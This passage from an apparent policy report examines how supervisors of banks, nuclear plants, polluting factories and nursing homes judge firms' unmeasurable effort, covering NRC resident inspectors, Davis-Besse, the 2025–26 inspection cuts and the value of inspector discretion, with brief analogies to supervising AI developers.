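The effect on lending was clearer. Stricter supervision reduced every type of lending in the study, including ordinary business loans, which defaulted less than other loans during the crisis. It also led banks to close branches and employ fewer people. Some of the lost lending may only have been keeping failing borrowers afloat, but sound borrowers probably lost credit too.

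All these results come from state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so they may not hold for the largest banks. Tomy also points out that every bank in the comparison had a supervisor, so the results show the effect of stricter supervision but not what would have happened without any.

Supervisors also changed the figures that everyone else relied on. Failing banks' reported equity fell by about 9 percentage points of assets in the five years before failure, and around 4 of those points came from revisions to accounts the banks had already submitted. The banks were especially likely to make these revisions just after an examination. Correia and colleagues emphasize this process more in the July 2026 version of *Supervising Failing Banks*. They argue that supervisors close banks based on hard information about equity, but that supervision helps produce that information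 by forcing banks to recognize losses.

This partly solves the verification problem. An examiner who suspects that loans are worth less than the bank says can make the bank write them down, and the lower equity figure then gives the agency legal grounds to act. The method depends on turning a doubt into an accounting entry, which examiners usually can't do with doubts about whether a board takes warnings seriously.

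### Risk outside a crisis

Several other studies measured risk-taking before banks got into trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district, and so got more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that ranked lower in theirs. According to a summary by Correia and colleagues, the banks that got more attention held safer loans and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

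Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) came closer to testing what happens when supervision disappears. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings institutions moved from Arkansas to Texas, and most of its staff did not go with it. The office then examined its institutions less often, and they took more risk and their failures became more costly. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), who similarly found that banks became riskier after agencies closed nearby supervisory offices.

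Banks also respond to individual grades, even undeserved ones. In Beyhaghi and colleagues' data, a grade one point worse than predicted reduced a bank's assets by 5.9 per cent and raised its capital ratio by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. *Noisy Experts?* found larger effects. When a tough examiner made a bank's grade one point worse, its capital rose by 24 per cent of the typical bank's level. Some of these responses lasted for three years.

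Supervision need not reduce useful lending. Altavilla and colleagues (2020) found that in several European countries it reduced credit to risky firms but increased credit to firms that were keeping up with their payments. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient American agency whose banks then moved to stricter supervisors. Correia and colleagues report that these banks corrected weaknesses in management and lending practices, and then lent more. The 2008 results may differ because of timing, since a bank can improve its methods more easily when it isn't in danger of failing.

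### Do banks put in more unmeasured effort?

Most of these studies measure grades, capital, lending or failures. A bank can improve its capital ratio just by lending less, and the property lender could do so without its directors ever discussing the risk manager's question. Luck also affects which banks fail, so a supervisor who predicts failures accurately may still misjudge effort. The studies therefore do not estimate how often careful and careless banks each get bad findings, which determines whether a bank benefits from being careful.

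Granja and Leuz's evidence is more relevant, because better management and lending practices usually take real work. But a bank might improve its written procedures mainly to satisfy a new examiner. Tomy notes that Correia and colleagues and Beyhaghi and colleagues say little about what supervisors do behind the scenes. If informal conversations changed how managers worked, researchers studying ratings could miss the change or wrongly attribute it to the rating.

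Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring diligence. They studied the ratings that lenders gave to large loans they shared. The ratings were too generous at first and then gradually fell, predictably given facts about the borrower, which suggests that lenders had not made full use of what they knew. Supervisors examined a partly random selection of the loans, and this made the ratings more realistic. The examinations also improved the ratings of other loans in the same bank's portfolio, which Gaul and colleagues interpret as a sign of learning.

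The spread to other loans is encouraging because it suggests that banks applied the lesson to work examiners had not checked. But a loan's rating can eventually be compared with whether the borrower repays, and examiners might check the other loans next time. A stronger test would randomly assign closer supervision to some banks, then have independent reviewers who did not know which banks had received it judge how each board had handled its internal warnings.

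## What do resident inspectors add at nuclear plants, and why were subjective grades dropped?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating power plant, so it can watch the work it supervises more closely than most bank examiners can. From 1980 it also graded plants by judgment, much as examiners grade banks. After complaints that the grades were inconsistent and the warnings came late, it switched in 2000 to performance indicators and findings ranked by risk. Neither system detected the acid that was eating through the top of a reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio.

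### How resident inspectors work

In the early 1970s, inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. In June 1974 the government began a two-year trial by moving two inspectors to where they could cover four sites. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977, starting with 20 sites.

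In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident made the programme more urgent but also drew staff away from it. That September the NRC had 40 residents in place, nine short of its goal. It had residents at every operating site by 1981, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the agency.

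According to the NRC, resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They also check whether the company has found and fixed its own problems, and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends.

Suppose a backup cooling pump fails a test on Monday. A resident inspector can read about it in the logbook that day, watch the repair on Tuesday, and ask the mechanics whether the pump has failed before. By Friday she can check whether the company looked for the cause or only replaced a part. An inspector who visited a month later would find a working pump and a completed form.

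Federal regulations give resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as its regular employees, as long as they follow the security and radiation rules, so the owner can't shut an inspector out after a disagreement. The owner must also give them free office space.

Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must also disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years, up from five in 1997, so the agency has accepted more risk that they become too familiar with plant staff in return for more experience. It also offers residents a special pay scale and money for relocating and staying in the job, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

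When a resident finds a problem, she tells the plant's staff, who must correct any breach of the rules, even a minor one. If the problem is more than minor, she documents it in a public report and the agency assesses how much risk it created. Serious problems go to regional managers and sometimes to headquarters, who can send more inspectors, issue a fine or order the plant to shut down. The resident can recommend a shutdown but can't order one herself.

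Early resident inspectors found basic mistakes that visitors had missed. At the NRC's *Briefing on Inspection Criteria, Evolution of Assessment, and SALP System* (1996), James Taylor, the agency's top staff official, recalled that inspectors could once walk through a plant and find safety systems that were not ready for use because somebody had left a valve shut. These discoveries became rarer as plant staff became more skilled.

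The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports 972 findings that inspectors made over ten years about how well plants identified and corrected their own problems. Only 12 ranked above the lowest level of risk, and none of those came from the special teams that visited every two years. Residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and when following up selected issues.

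This suggests that regular contact reveals things that a scheduled review misses, though residents and regional inspectors also had many more hours to find them. Nobody can compare these plants with similar ones that lacked residents, because the NRC put residents everywhere within a few years.

### Grading plants from 1 to 3

The NRC was already grading plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. The lowest possible grade was a C, for acceptable performance, and Three Mile Island had received B's, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

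After the accident the agency introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. (A licensee is a company with a licence to run a plant.) Every 12 to 18 months a board graded each plant in several areas, such as operations, maintenance and radiation protection. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Review of NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance Program (SALP)* (1989) describes the process. The board usually included regional managers, headquarters officials and the plant's senior resident inspector. They discussed the evidence and decided each grade by majority vote. The head of the regional office could change the board's report, which the agency then published and usually discussed with the company at a public meeting.

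| Category | Performance | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High level | May reduce its attention |
| 2 | Satisfactory | Keeps its attention at normal levels |
| 3 | Minimally acceptable, with evident weaknesses | Increases its attention |

A company with good grades could expect fewer inspections and a longer wait until its next assessment. As in Harrington's model of enforcement, lighter scrutiny rewarded good behaviour but also made it easier for a good plant to decline unnoticed.

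Unlike bank ratings, SALP grades were public. Financial analysts used them to rate utilities, newspapers reported them, and a trade publication compared plants by their average grades. The grades also had some influence on the electricity prices that state commissions allowed. Companies therefore had a reason to care about their grades even if the NRC did little in response, but an inconsistent grade could also harm them.

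The Inspector General thought SALP was useful overall but found that the three regions in the review applied it differently. They differed most in how they treated plants that had been shut down for a long time. One region kept grading them in every area. Another recorded that an assessment period had passed but gave no grades. In the third region, the Tennessee Valley Authority's plants had received no assessment since they shut down in 1985.

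Part of the difficulty was that SALP had no failing grade. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding control-room staff asleep on the job. The board judged some areas of the plant's performance unacceptable, but the agency's summary of past grades showed only an "N" for them, which could also mean that inspectors had too little evidence to give a grade. Davis-Besse received an "N" in every area for a period that included a serious loss of cooling water to its steam generators in 1985, and the Inspector General could not tell whether those marks indicated poor performance.

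The NRC also had no national system for checking whether regions assigned inspectors according to the grades. A company therefore had little assurance that it would receive the main official reward for a Category 1 grade.

The reasons for a grade could be hard to challenge. Lochbaum (2014), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, points out that each grade covered a large area of work over a long period, so assessors could easily pick a few examples to support what they already believed. Lochbaum thinks the system that replaced SALP is imperfect but better.

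### Inspectors knew, but the agency waited

By the mid-1990s the main complaint about SALP and the NRC's other assessments was that they came too late. Several plants had declined for years before the agency acted firmly. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC, asked at the 1996 briefing why its assessments had not given an earlier warning.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) examined three plants with long histories of poor performance: Millstone in Connecticut, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska. The NRC often knew about their problems. At Salem, it listed 43 deficiencies that the company had to address before restarting its reactors, and all but five had existed while the plant was running.

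In May 1993 workers at Millstone found a leak in a high-pressure steam line. They tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix the leak without shutting down the reactor, and eventually made it worse. The senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, according to another inspector at the plant, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no basis for it in the regulations. The NRC's former top staff official told GAO that he would have ordered an immediate shutdown if he had known.

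The NRC later fined the company $237,500, which was less than the cost to a plant owner of a one-day shutdown, at least $249,000 by the agency's own estimate. The inspector's judgment was probably good, but it had no effect until the damage forced a shutdown, and the fine was too small to make the company more careful.

Company promises also delayed action by the NRC. Millstone's managers repeatedly announced improvement programmes and reorganizations, which the Inspector General said had "lulled" NRC staff into giving them too much time. The agency would then wait a year or two to see whether a plan had worked. Some things improved, but not permanently. Because a company can produce plans much more easily than results, a supervisor who rewards effort needs to check that a new plan has changed the work.

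Judgment was also a problem. Current and former inspectors told GAO that they couldn't easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. The NRC kept a Watch List of plants that needed extra attention, but had no precise criteria for adding them. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen found ten unlisted plants with performance indicators similar to those of listed plants.

Resident inspectors, who knew a plant best, had also lost influence over its grades. Senior residents had once sat on SALP boards and, as a commissioner recalled at the 1996 briefing, done much of the drafting. By 1996 the boards consisted only of senior managers from the regions and headquarters, though residents still supplied information.

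GAO and Arthur Andersen wanted the NRC to assess plant management more directly. Industry and agency officials agreed that competent management was critical to safety, but the NRC had dropped management assessment from its inspection guidance in the early 1990s, and it deliberately kept the subject out of its reports on individual inspections. Officials told GAO that managing plants was the companies' responsibility and that the NRC lacked the skills to assess it. GAO recommended that the NRC make management assessment a mandatory part of inspection, using trained assessors and objective criteria.

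The commissioners put more emphasis on reducing subjectivity, and in March 1997 they told staff to develop objective standards and make better use of early signs of decline (NRC, 1997). This was a reasonable response to inconsistent grades. But the resident inspector at Millstone had recognized the danger without a new measure, so better standards would help with that kind of failure only if they also forced managers to act.

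### Coloured findings and automatic responses

The Reactor Oversight Process replaced SALP on 2 April 2000 (NRC, 2022). It relies mainly on performance indicators and inspections. Companies report the indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Inspectors look for weaknesses in the company's work, and the agency ranks each finding by its importance to safety.

Both receive a colour, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red for the most serious. For many findings, analysts estimate how much the weakness increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything larger is red.

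Suppose losing the backup pump for a full year would raise the chance of core damage by 20 in a million. If poor maintenance left the pump unusable for three months, the increase would be a quarter of that, or five in a million, and the finding would be white. If the company repaired it after two weeks, the increase would be about 0.8 in a million and the finding would be green. The colour measures the danger the mistake created, which helps in deciding how urgently to respond. But it is an imperfect measure of effort, because equally careless maintenance might affect a vital pump at one plant and a minor one at another.

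The NRC then combines the colours using a table called the Action Matrix, which sets the range of responses. Plants with only green results receive the standard inspections. Worse results bring more inspections and meetings with more senior officials. The NRC can depart from the table but treats this as a formal deviation.

This makes it harder for managers to ignore bad results. When results began to slip at Arizona's Palo Verde plant, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). The extra inspections then found several more problems. As the plant fell into worse columns of the table, the owner replaced its senior managers. Millstone's owner had also resisted criticism, but at Palo Verde the process kept adding pressure.

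Safety has improved since 2000. The NRC's 2026 review found that the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Findings worse than green were about 70 per cent less common after 2015 than in 2000–2014. However, the agency attributes much of that fall to changes in plant equipment and some to new thresholds for security findings. Performance was also improving in the SALP years, according to GAO's 1997 report. The figures therefore don't show how much the new process contributed.

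### The judgment that survived

Inspectors still have to decide whether a problem is more than minor. Regions applied that threshold so differently that the gap between their numbers of green findings became a concern and peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 improved consistency, but inspectors who joined later had not received it, and in 2026 the NRC still considered the screening questions open to subjective interpretation. Replacing SALP moved some of the disagreement from the final grade to the first decision about whether to record a problem.

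Assessing safety culture also takes judgment. Safety culture is how a company's people think about safety and act on it, including whether they question doubtful results and report problems. The new process had no separate colour for it. The NRC expected a poor culture to cause failures that would show up in the indicators or the inspection findings.

Inspectors can still identify a cultural cause behind a finding, such as a habit of making decisions without enough evidence. If several findings have the same cause, the agency can raise it with the company as a wider problem. Residents also monitor whether employees feel free to report safety concerns, and the regional office can order a closer inspection if something seems wrong. This lets inspectors act on information they can't measure without giving an overall grade, but it works only if the problem produces findings or somebody speaks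 up.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse, a serious safety problem developed while the plant's results looked good. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water leaked through cracked tubes in the lid of the steel reactor vessel, and the acid corroded the lid. In March 2002 workers found a hole in the lid where only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

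The plant had resident inspectors on site throughout. According to GAO, inspectors knew about signs of leaking tubes and corrosion but didn't recognize their importance or fully pass on what they knew. They saw the signs because they had daily access to the plant, but they lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret them. If they had described the signs fully to a corrosion expert, the agency would have had a better chance of understanding them.

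The indicators didn't reveal the corrosion because they mostly counted events such as unexpected shutdowns, and the lid could corrode for years without causing one. SALP's subjective grades hadn't revealed it either, although the company's investigators estimated that the leak began in the mid-1990s, when the NRC was still giving those grades.

The agency also missed a chance to find the hole sooner. CBS News reported that Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection in the autumn of 2001 because of cracking in similar tubes. The NRC let the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wait for a maintenance shutdown planned for the following year. In December 2002, the agency's Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to reduce the cost to the company. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later accepted responsibility for its employees' false statements to the NRC about the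 condition of the lid.

An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable, and that the agency, the company and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. The NRC (2004) told GAO that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced account of the agency's actions. GAO still doubted that the NRC had dealt with all the causes. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

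Bringing back SALP grades would not have solved these problems, because inspectors needed to understand the evidence in front of them and senior officials needed to be willing to impose a costly shutdown before they had proof of damage. In 2006 the NRC gave judgment a larger role by adding more explicit assessments of safety culture to the Reactor Oversight Process. These assessments can direct attention to a company that tolerates unexplained rust, but an inspector still has to recognize that the rust matters.

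### The industry's confidential grades

Nuclear companies also judge one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate its members' plants. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, who are well placed to distinguish good work from work that is only presented well. INPO grades each plant but does not publish the results.

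In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits this system with surprising success in improving the industry's safety. The companies are hostages of each other because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so executives have a reason to put pressure on a careless competitor. The grades also directly affect companies' finances, because the industry's mutual insurer has considered them when setting premiums.

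Confidential grades may encourage companies to be frank with their reviewers, since criticism won't immediately reach the newspapers. But outsiders can't easily check whether INPO is too lenient, and its members share an interest in avoiding stricter regulation. In 1986 INPO urged the NRC not to adopt its own performance indicators for formal regulatory use, according to GAO's 1997 report. INPO was also evaluating Davis-Besse while the plant's reactor lid corroded.

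The NRC can use INPO's evaluations to supplement its own work, and GAO (1991) examined this relationship for Congress. Both organizations became more active after 1979, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the industry's improvement. The industry's experience supports using peers to judge good work, but it doesn't show that their judgment would be enough without a regulator that can close a plant.

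### Fewer inspections since 2025

The NRC is reducing its inspections more than at any time since the Reactor Oversight Process began. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told it to look for improvements. In May 2025 President Trump directed it, through Executive Order 14300, to reduce unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks. From July 2025 inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the usual number. Staff then proposed larger cuts in February 2026. The table shows the yearly hours of standard inspection per site before any of these changes and under the staff's proposal.

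| Area | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Correcting problems, following up events and checking indicators | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The commissioners approved the plan in March, with some changes. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) kept the team inspections of how companies correct problems, which staff had wanted to merge into residents' work, but made them smaller and less frequent. It also reduced engineering inspections further, from once a year to once every three years. These inspections, meant to catch hidden design flaws, will fall from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58, a cut of almost 80 per cent, based on the figure in the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution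 (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. At Millstone, the NRC had failed for years to notice that the plant was operating outside its approved design, and Jackson blamed this partly on the agency ending such inspections too early.

The NRC (2026) argues that the industry's strong performance justifies the cuts and that inspectors can now focus on what matters most. It has kept at least two residents at each plant. They will take over some work from regional specialists, which should preserve daily contact but may raise questions outside their expertise. Staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing inspectors' views and industry performance. The lack of recent trouble is some evidence that plants control this corrosion better, but past inspections may be one reason for the improvement.

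The threshold for recording a finding is also rising. A problem will generally count as more than minor only if it has had an actual impact, such as an unexpected shutdown or the loss of safety equipment. A weakness that could make equipment less reliable in future will usually count as minor. American bank regulators made a similar change when they tied serious criticism more closely to material financial harm.

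The new threshold should make inspectors more consistent, and companies must still correct minor breaches. But an inspector who saw unexplained rust might now have to treat it as minor until someone showed it had damaged something important. Staff acknowledged that recording fewer findings could affect the assessment of wider problems, which is where the process deals with safety culture. They also acknowledged that the inspection cuts could cause the agency to miss hidden problems or be slower to notice a decline. One of the four regional offices did not concur with the proposal, and the NRC withheld from publication a formal internal objection to the new threshold.

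In April, the commissioners approved a plan that will cut the resources used for security inspections by about half (NRC, 2026). The agency is also moving staff from oversight to licensing. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, notes that the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors. Regional inspectors will train to help with licensing, so fewer of them may be available when a plant starts to decline.

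The NRC's independence is under pressure too. Congress created it as an independent agency, but the executive order set a direction for both its licensing and its oversight. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the agency's chairman about the reforms, which cover 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The letter supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the reforms' combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

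The commissioners have asked for such an evaluation, but only after the changes take effect. They suspended a review, due after January 2027, of the previous engineering inspections, and staff expect to finish assessing the new programme in December 2028. The commissioners said the agency could adjust inspections again if safety declined significantly. For that safeguard to work, the agency would have to notice a decline early, despite fewer hours of inspection and a higher threshold for recording findings.

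## Do inspectors with discretion do better than inspectors with rules?

Inspectors can have discretion over whom to inspect, how to grade what they find, and how hard to punish it. An agency can grant one of these freedoms without the others, and their effects differ. In the Indian state of Gujarat, visits to factories that officials chose achieved far more per visit than random visits would have. In California, the freedom to vary penalties brought smaller gains. Australian nursing-home inspectors, who graded homes against a few broad standards, seem to have agreed with one another more than American inspectors did using hundreds of detailed rules.

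When effort can't be measured, discretion over grading matters most, because somebody still has to judge whether a firm's work was careful, however well officials choose which firms to visit and what penalties to set. In the earlier calculation of when careful work is worthwhile for a firm, grading determines how much more likely a careless firm is than a careful one to get a bad finding. Discretion over whom to inspect affects how often firms are inspected, and discretion over penalties affects how severe the penalty for a bad finding is.

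### Choosing whom to inspect

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator that began in August 2009 and covered 960 industrial plants. The researchers picked half of the plants at random and doubled their rate of inspection, but officials could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits. The other 480 plants had only the regulator's usual inspections.

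Many plants were breaking the law when the experiment began. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), inspectors had visited the average plant about 1.2 times in the previous year. They had taken pollution readings at only about 42 per cent of plants, and roughly 85 per cent of those had at least one reading above the legal limit.

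Doubling the inspections nevertheless did little good. At the end of the experiment, about 60 per cent of pollution readings at plants without extra inspections were within the limit. Extra inspections raised that share by only 2 to 2.5 percentage points and hardly changed average pollution.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits officials had chosen themselves. The regulator usually left even heavy polluters alone. Judging by its records, it took no further action after about 85 per cent of readings within the limit and about 70 per cent of readings more than five times the limit. The officials who decided whether to act did not know which reports came from the experiment, so they can't have singled those reports out to ignore.

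Pursuing a single plant could take months and several inspections, so an agency has good reason to save its visits for the worst polluters. Inspectors visited one plant in September 2008, and the regulator ordered it to close in January. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more inspections the regulator ordered it to close again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator withdrew the order in late June.

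No group of plants had only random inspections, so Duflo and colleagues used a model to estimate the value of letting officials choose which plants to inspect. In the model, the regulator has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The researchers estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment, then simulated assigning the same number of inspections at random. By this estimate, the inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones would have. Officials visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

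Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. Officials can still do much better than chance with poor information. Suppose one plant in ten is an extreme polluter. Ten random visits will find one on average. An official whose hunches are right 30 per cent of the time will find three, but will still waste the other seven visits.

Random visits are an easy comparison to beat, though. A fixed rule that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst past readings might achieve much of the same benefit. The model also assumes that officials want to reduce pollution as much as possible, which may not be true of those under a firm's influence.

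A supervisor of AI developers would also have to choose which projects to spend her limited time on, and the Gujarat results suggest that she should be free to follow her suspicions. But an inspector in Gujarat could test a suspicion by sampling a plant's air or water. A supervisor who suspects that a safety team has been careless can't take an equivalent sample, so she depends much more on her ability to judge the team's work.

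### Deciding how hard to punish

*Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) uses records from 2000 to 2014 on 228 California plants that treat household wastewater. Regional water boards could adjust a plant's penalty based on factors such as its past conduct, its ability to pay and the sensitivity of the water it polluted.

State law also required a penalty of at least $3,000 for each serious or frequently repeated violation, but officials imposed one within four years for only 42 per cent of such violations in 2000–2002. That share doubled after the state introduced a new computer system and a central enforcement office in the mid-2000s. Before these changes, officials therefore had a good deal of discretion in practice, because they could fail to impose the required penalty.

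Kang and Silveira used the plants' response to this stricter enforcement to estimate what compliance cost them. They then simulated several changes in how officials set penalties. California did not make these changes, so the results depend on the model.

| Simulated change | Average violations | Average penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant faces the same schedule of penalties | −6% | +1% |
| Each plant pays a fixed amount per violation | −6% | +16% |
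| Officials value compliance very highly and find penalties cheap to impose | −51% | +77% |

Giving every plant the same penalty schedule would reduce violations by 6 per cent and hardly raise penalties. But violations would increase at many major plants, mostly those that discharge more than a million gallons a day, because officials had been treating them more strictly. Officials who could tailor penalties to each plant could achieve the same reduction with total penalties 2.5 per cent lower, which is a fairly small gain from discretion.

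Because the boards had been charging higher rates to plants with many violations, a fixed amount per violation would require 10 per cent more in penalties to keep violations at their existing level. But a legislature could write rising penalties into a rule, so this result supports a well-designed schedule more than it supports an official's judgment. The same is true of a related study that Kang and Silveira cite, in which Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) found that American air-pollution regulators could impose lower fines on average by treating repeat offenders more severely.

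Discretion over penalties did not make punishment very arbitrary. When Kang and Silveira simulated putting every plant under an official with the same priorities, the spread in penalties shrank by only 11 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the differences in punishment came from differences in the plants' compliance costs. A bank's grade, by contrast, depends partly on which examiner it gets.

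Officials' priorities still mattered in some places. They set penalties as if a violation did 47 per cent more harm in a county with high household incomes than in a poorer one. Kang and Silveira suggest that this reflected what local residents wanted. People in poorer counties might reasonably complain of weaker protection.

The last row of the table gives an upper limit on how many violations might result from officials caring too little about compliance, whether through corruption or lack of dedication. Kang and Silveira advise caution about this figure because they assumed officials with extreme priorities. But the possible effect is far larger than that of making officials treat every plant alike, so an agency may gain more from motivating its officials than from changing how much discretion they have.

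This evidence has little direct bearing on effort that cannot be measured. The officials in the model cannot see how hard a plant tries to comply, and they set penalties based on violations alone. Companies themselves reported 95 per cent of the water-quality violations recorded statewide. An AI supervisor with the same freedom over penalties would still need some way to recognize careful work that did not show up in the companies' reports.

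### Deciding how to grade

Nursing-home inspectors must grade things about as hard to measure as safety effort, such as whether staff respect residents' dignity. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared how consistently Australian and American inspectors grade them.

Australia introduced 31 broad nursing-home standards in 1987, after negotiations among governments, the homes, unions and consumer groups. One called for a homelike environment, and inspectors received only brief guidance on what to look for. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and state regulations brought the total to over a thousand for most inspectors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite initially expected the Australian inspectors' grades to be unreliable.

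To test this, they arranged for an experienced nurse to inspect 50 Australian homes at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then graded every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The nurse and the team gave the same grade for homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after they compared evidence.

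American inspectors did much worse in similar tests. State and federal teams visited 20 Wisconsin homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies in all, but agreed on only 8 per cent of them. In Tennessee, a second team arrived a day after the first and cited only a quarter of the regulations the first team cited. In the best American result, two teams visited 13 homes at the same time and agreed on 58 per cent of the deficiencies.

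These percentages make the gap look larger than it is because they measure agreement differently. Suppose two American teams each check 500 rules and cite 20, but only five of their citations match. They agree on 5 of the 35 rules that either team cited, or 14 per cent, but they give the same verdict on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 per cent. The second figure is closer to how the Australian study counted agreement on each standard.

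Easy passes don't fully explain why the Australian inspectors agreed. Fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the nurses and teams agreed about as often on bad grades as on good ones. The Australian system was probably more consistent, but these studies can't show by how much.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite based their explanation on watching 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not keep so many rules in mind. A team would typically notice a problem, search for a rule that it broke, and mark the remaining rules as met without discussing them. What a team noticed depended on its members, since nurses tended to find nursing problems and pharmacists found pharmacy problems. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its dietary problems looked too serious to check in the time available. A dietician returned two weeks later and failed the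 home on many of the same rules.

Adding rules also gave inspectors more discretion. They could cite the same fault as a repeat violation, a minor lapse with no real consequences, or both. An Australian team had few enough standards that it could discuss the evidence on each one, collect any that was missing, and explain its grades to the home's managers.

Detailed procedures were also easier to game. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Until 1990, American inspectors had to check a random sample of residents. Some secretly added residents who seemed neglected. They thought following up a sign of trouble was more important than keeping the sample random, and their reasoning fits the evidence from Gujarat.

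Directors of Australian nursing homes seem to have understood what the broad standards meant. Braithwaite and Braithwaite asked 410 directors to grade their own homes soon after an inspection, and their grades matched the inspectors' 92 per cent of the time on average. That agreement is encouraging for AI supervision, which needs the same kind of shared understanding. But 93 per cent of Australian directors had taken a course on the standards, and those surveyed may partly have been repeating what the inspectors had just told them.

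Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit their conclusion may be wrong, since all the studies were small and had flaws. Some of the American disagreement may have come from inspectors having more rules under which to file the same fault. In the Australian test, the nurse and the official team worked in the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspect grades were much less consistent between states.

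A more serious doubt is that inspectors can all agree and still be wrong. One Australian standard covered residents' control over their own money. A team would ask staff how they managed residents' accounts, look at some documents, and ask residents whether they had any problems. Two teams that did this would usually give the same grade, but both could miss a fraud that a full audit would reveal. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors on their first visits.

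Braithwaite and Braithwaite therefore suggest adding some American methods to the Australian system, such as systematically watching staff treat residents. The supervisor of an AI safety team could likewise ask a few broad questions about how the team searched for failures, then repeat part of the search herself to see what the team missed.

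## Why are supervisors so often too lenient?

A strict supervisor gets into trouble straight away because the firm complains to her bosses, while the harm from leniency comes later and often goes unnoticed. This probably explains more of the leniency in bank supervision than supervisors' hopes of getting a job at a bank, though the evidence for every explanation is incomplete. The best-documented case is Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve later published many of the confidential letters its supervisors had sent the bank.

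### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB took deposits from technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. As money poured into those firms, the bank grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. At the end of 2022, 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The industry figure was about 45 per cent. Uninsured depositors can lose money if a bank fails, so they have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

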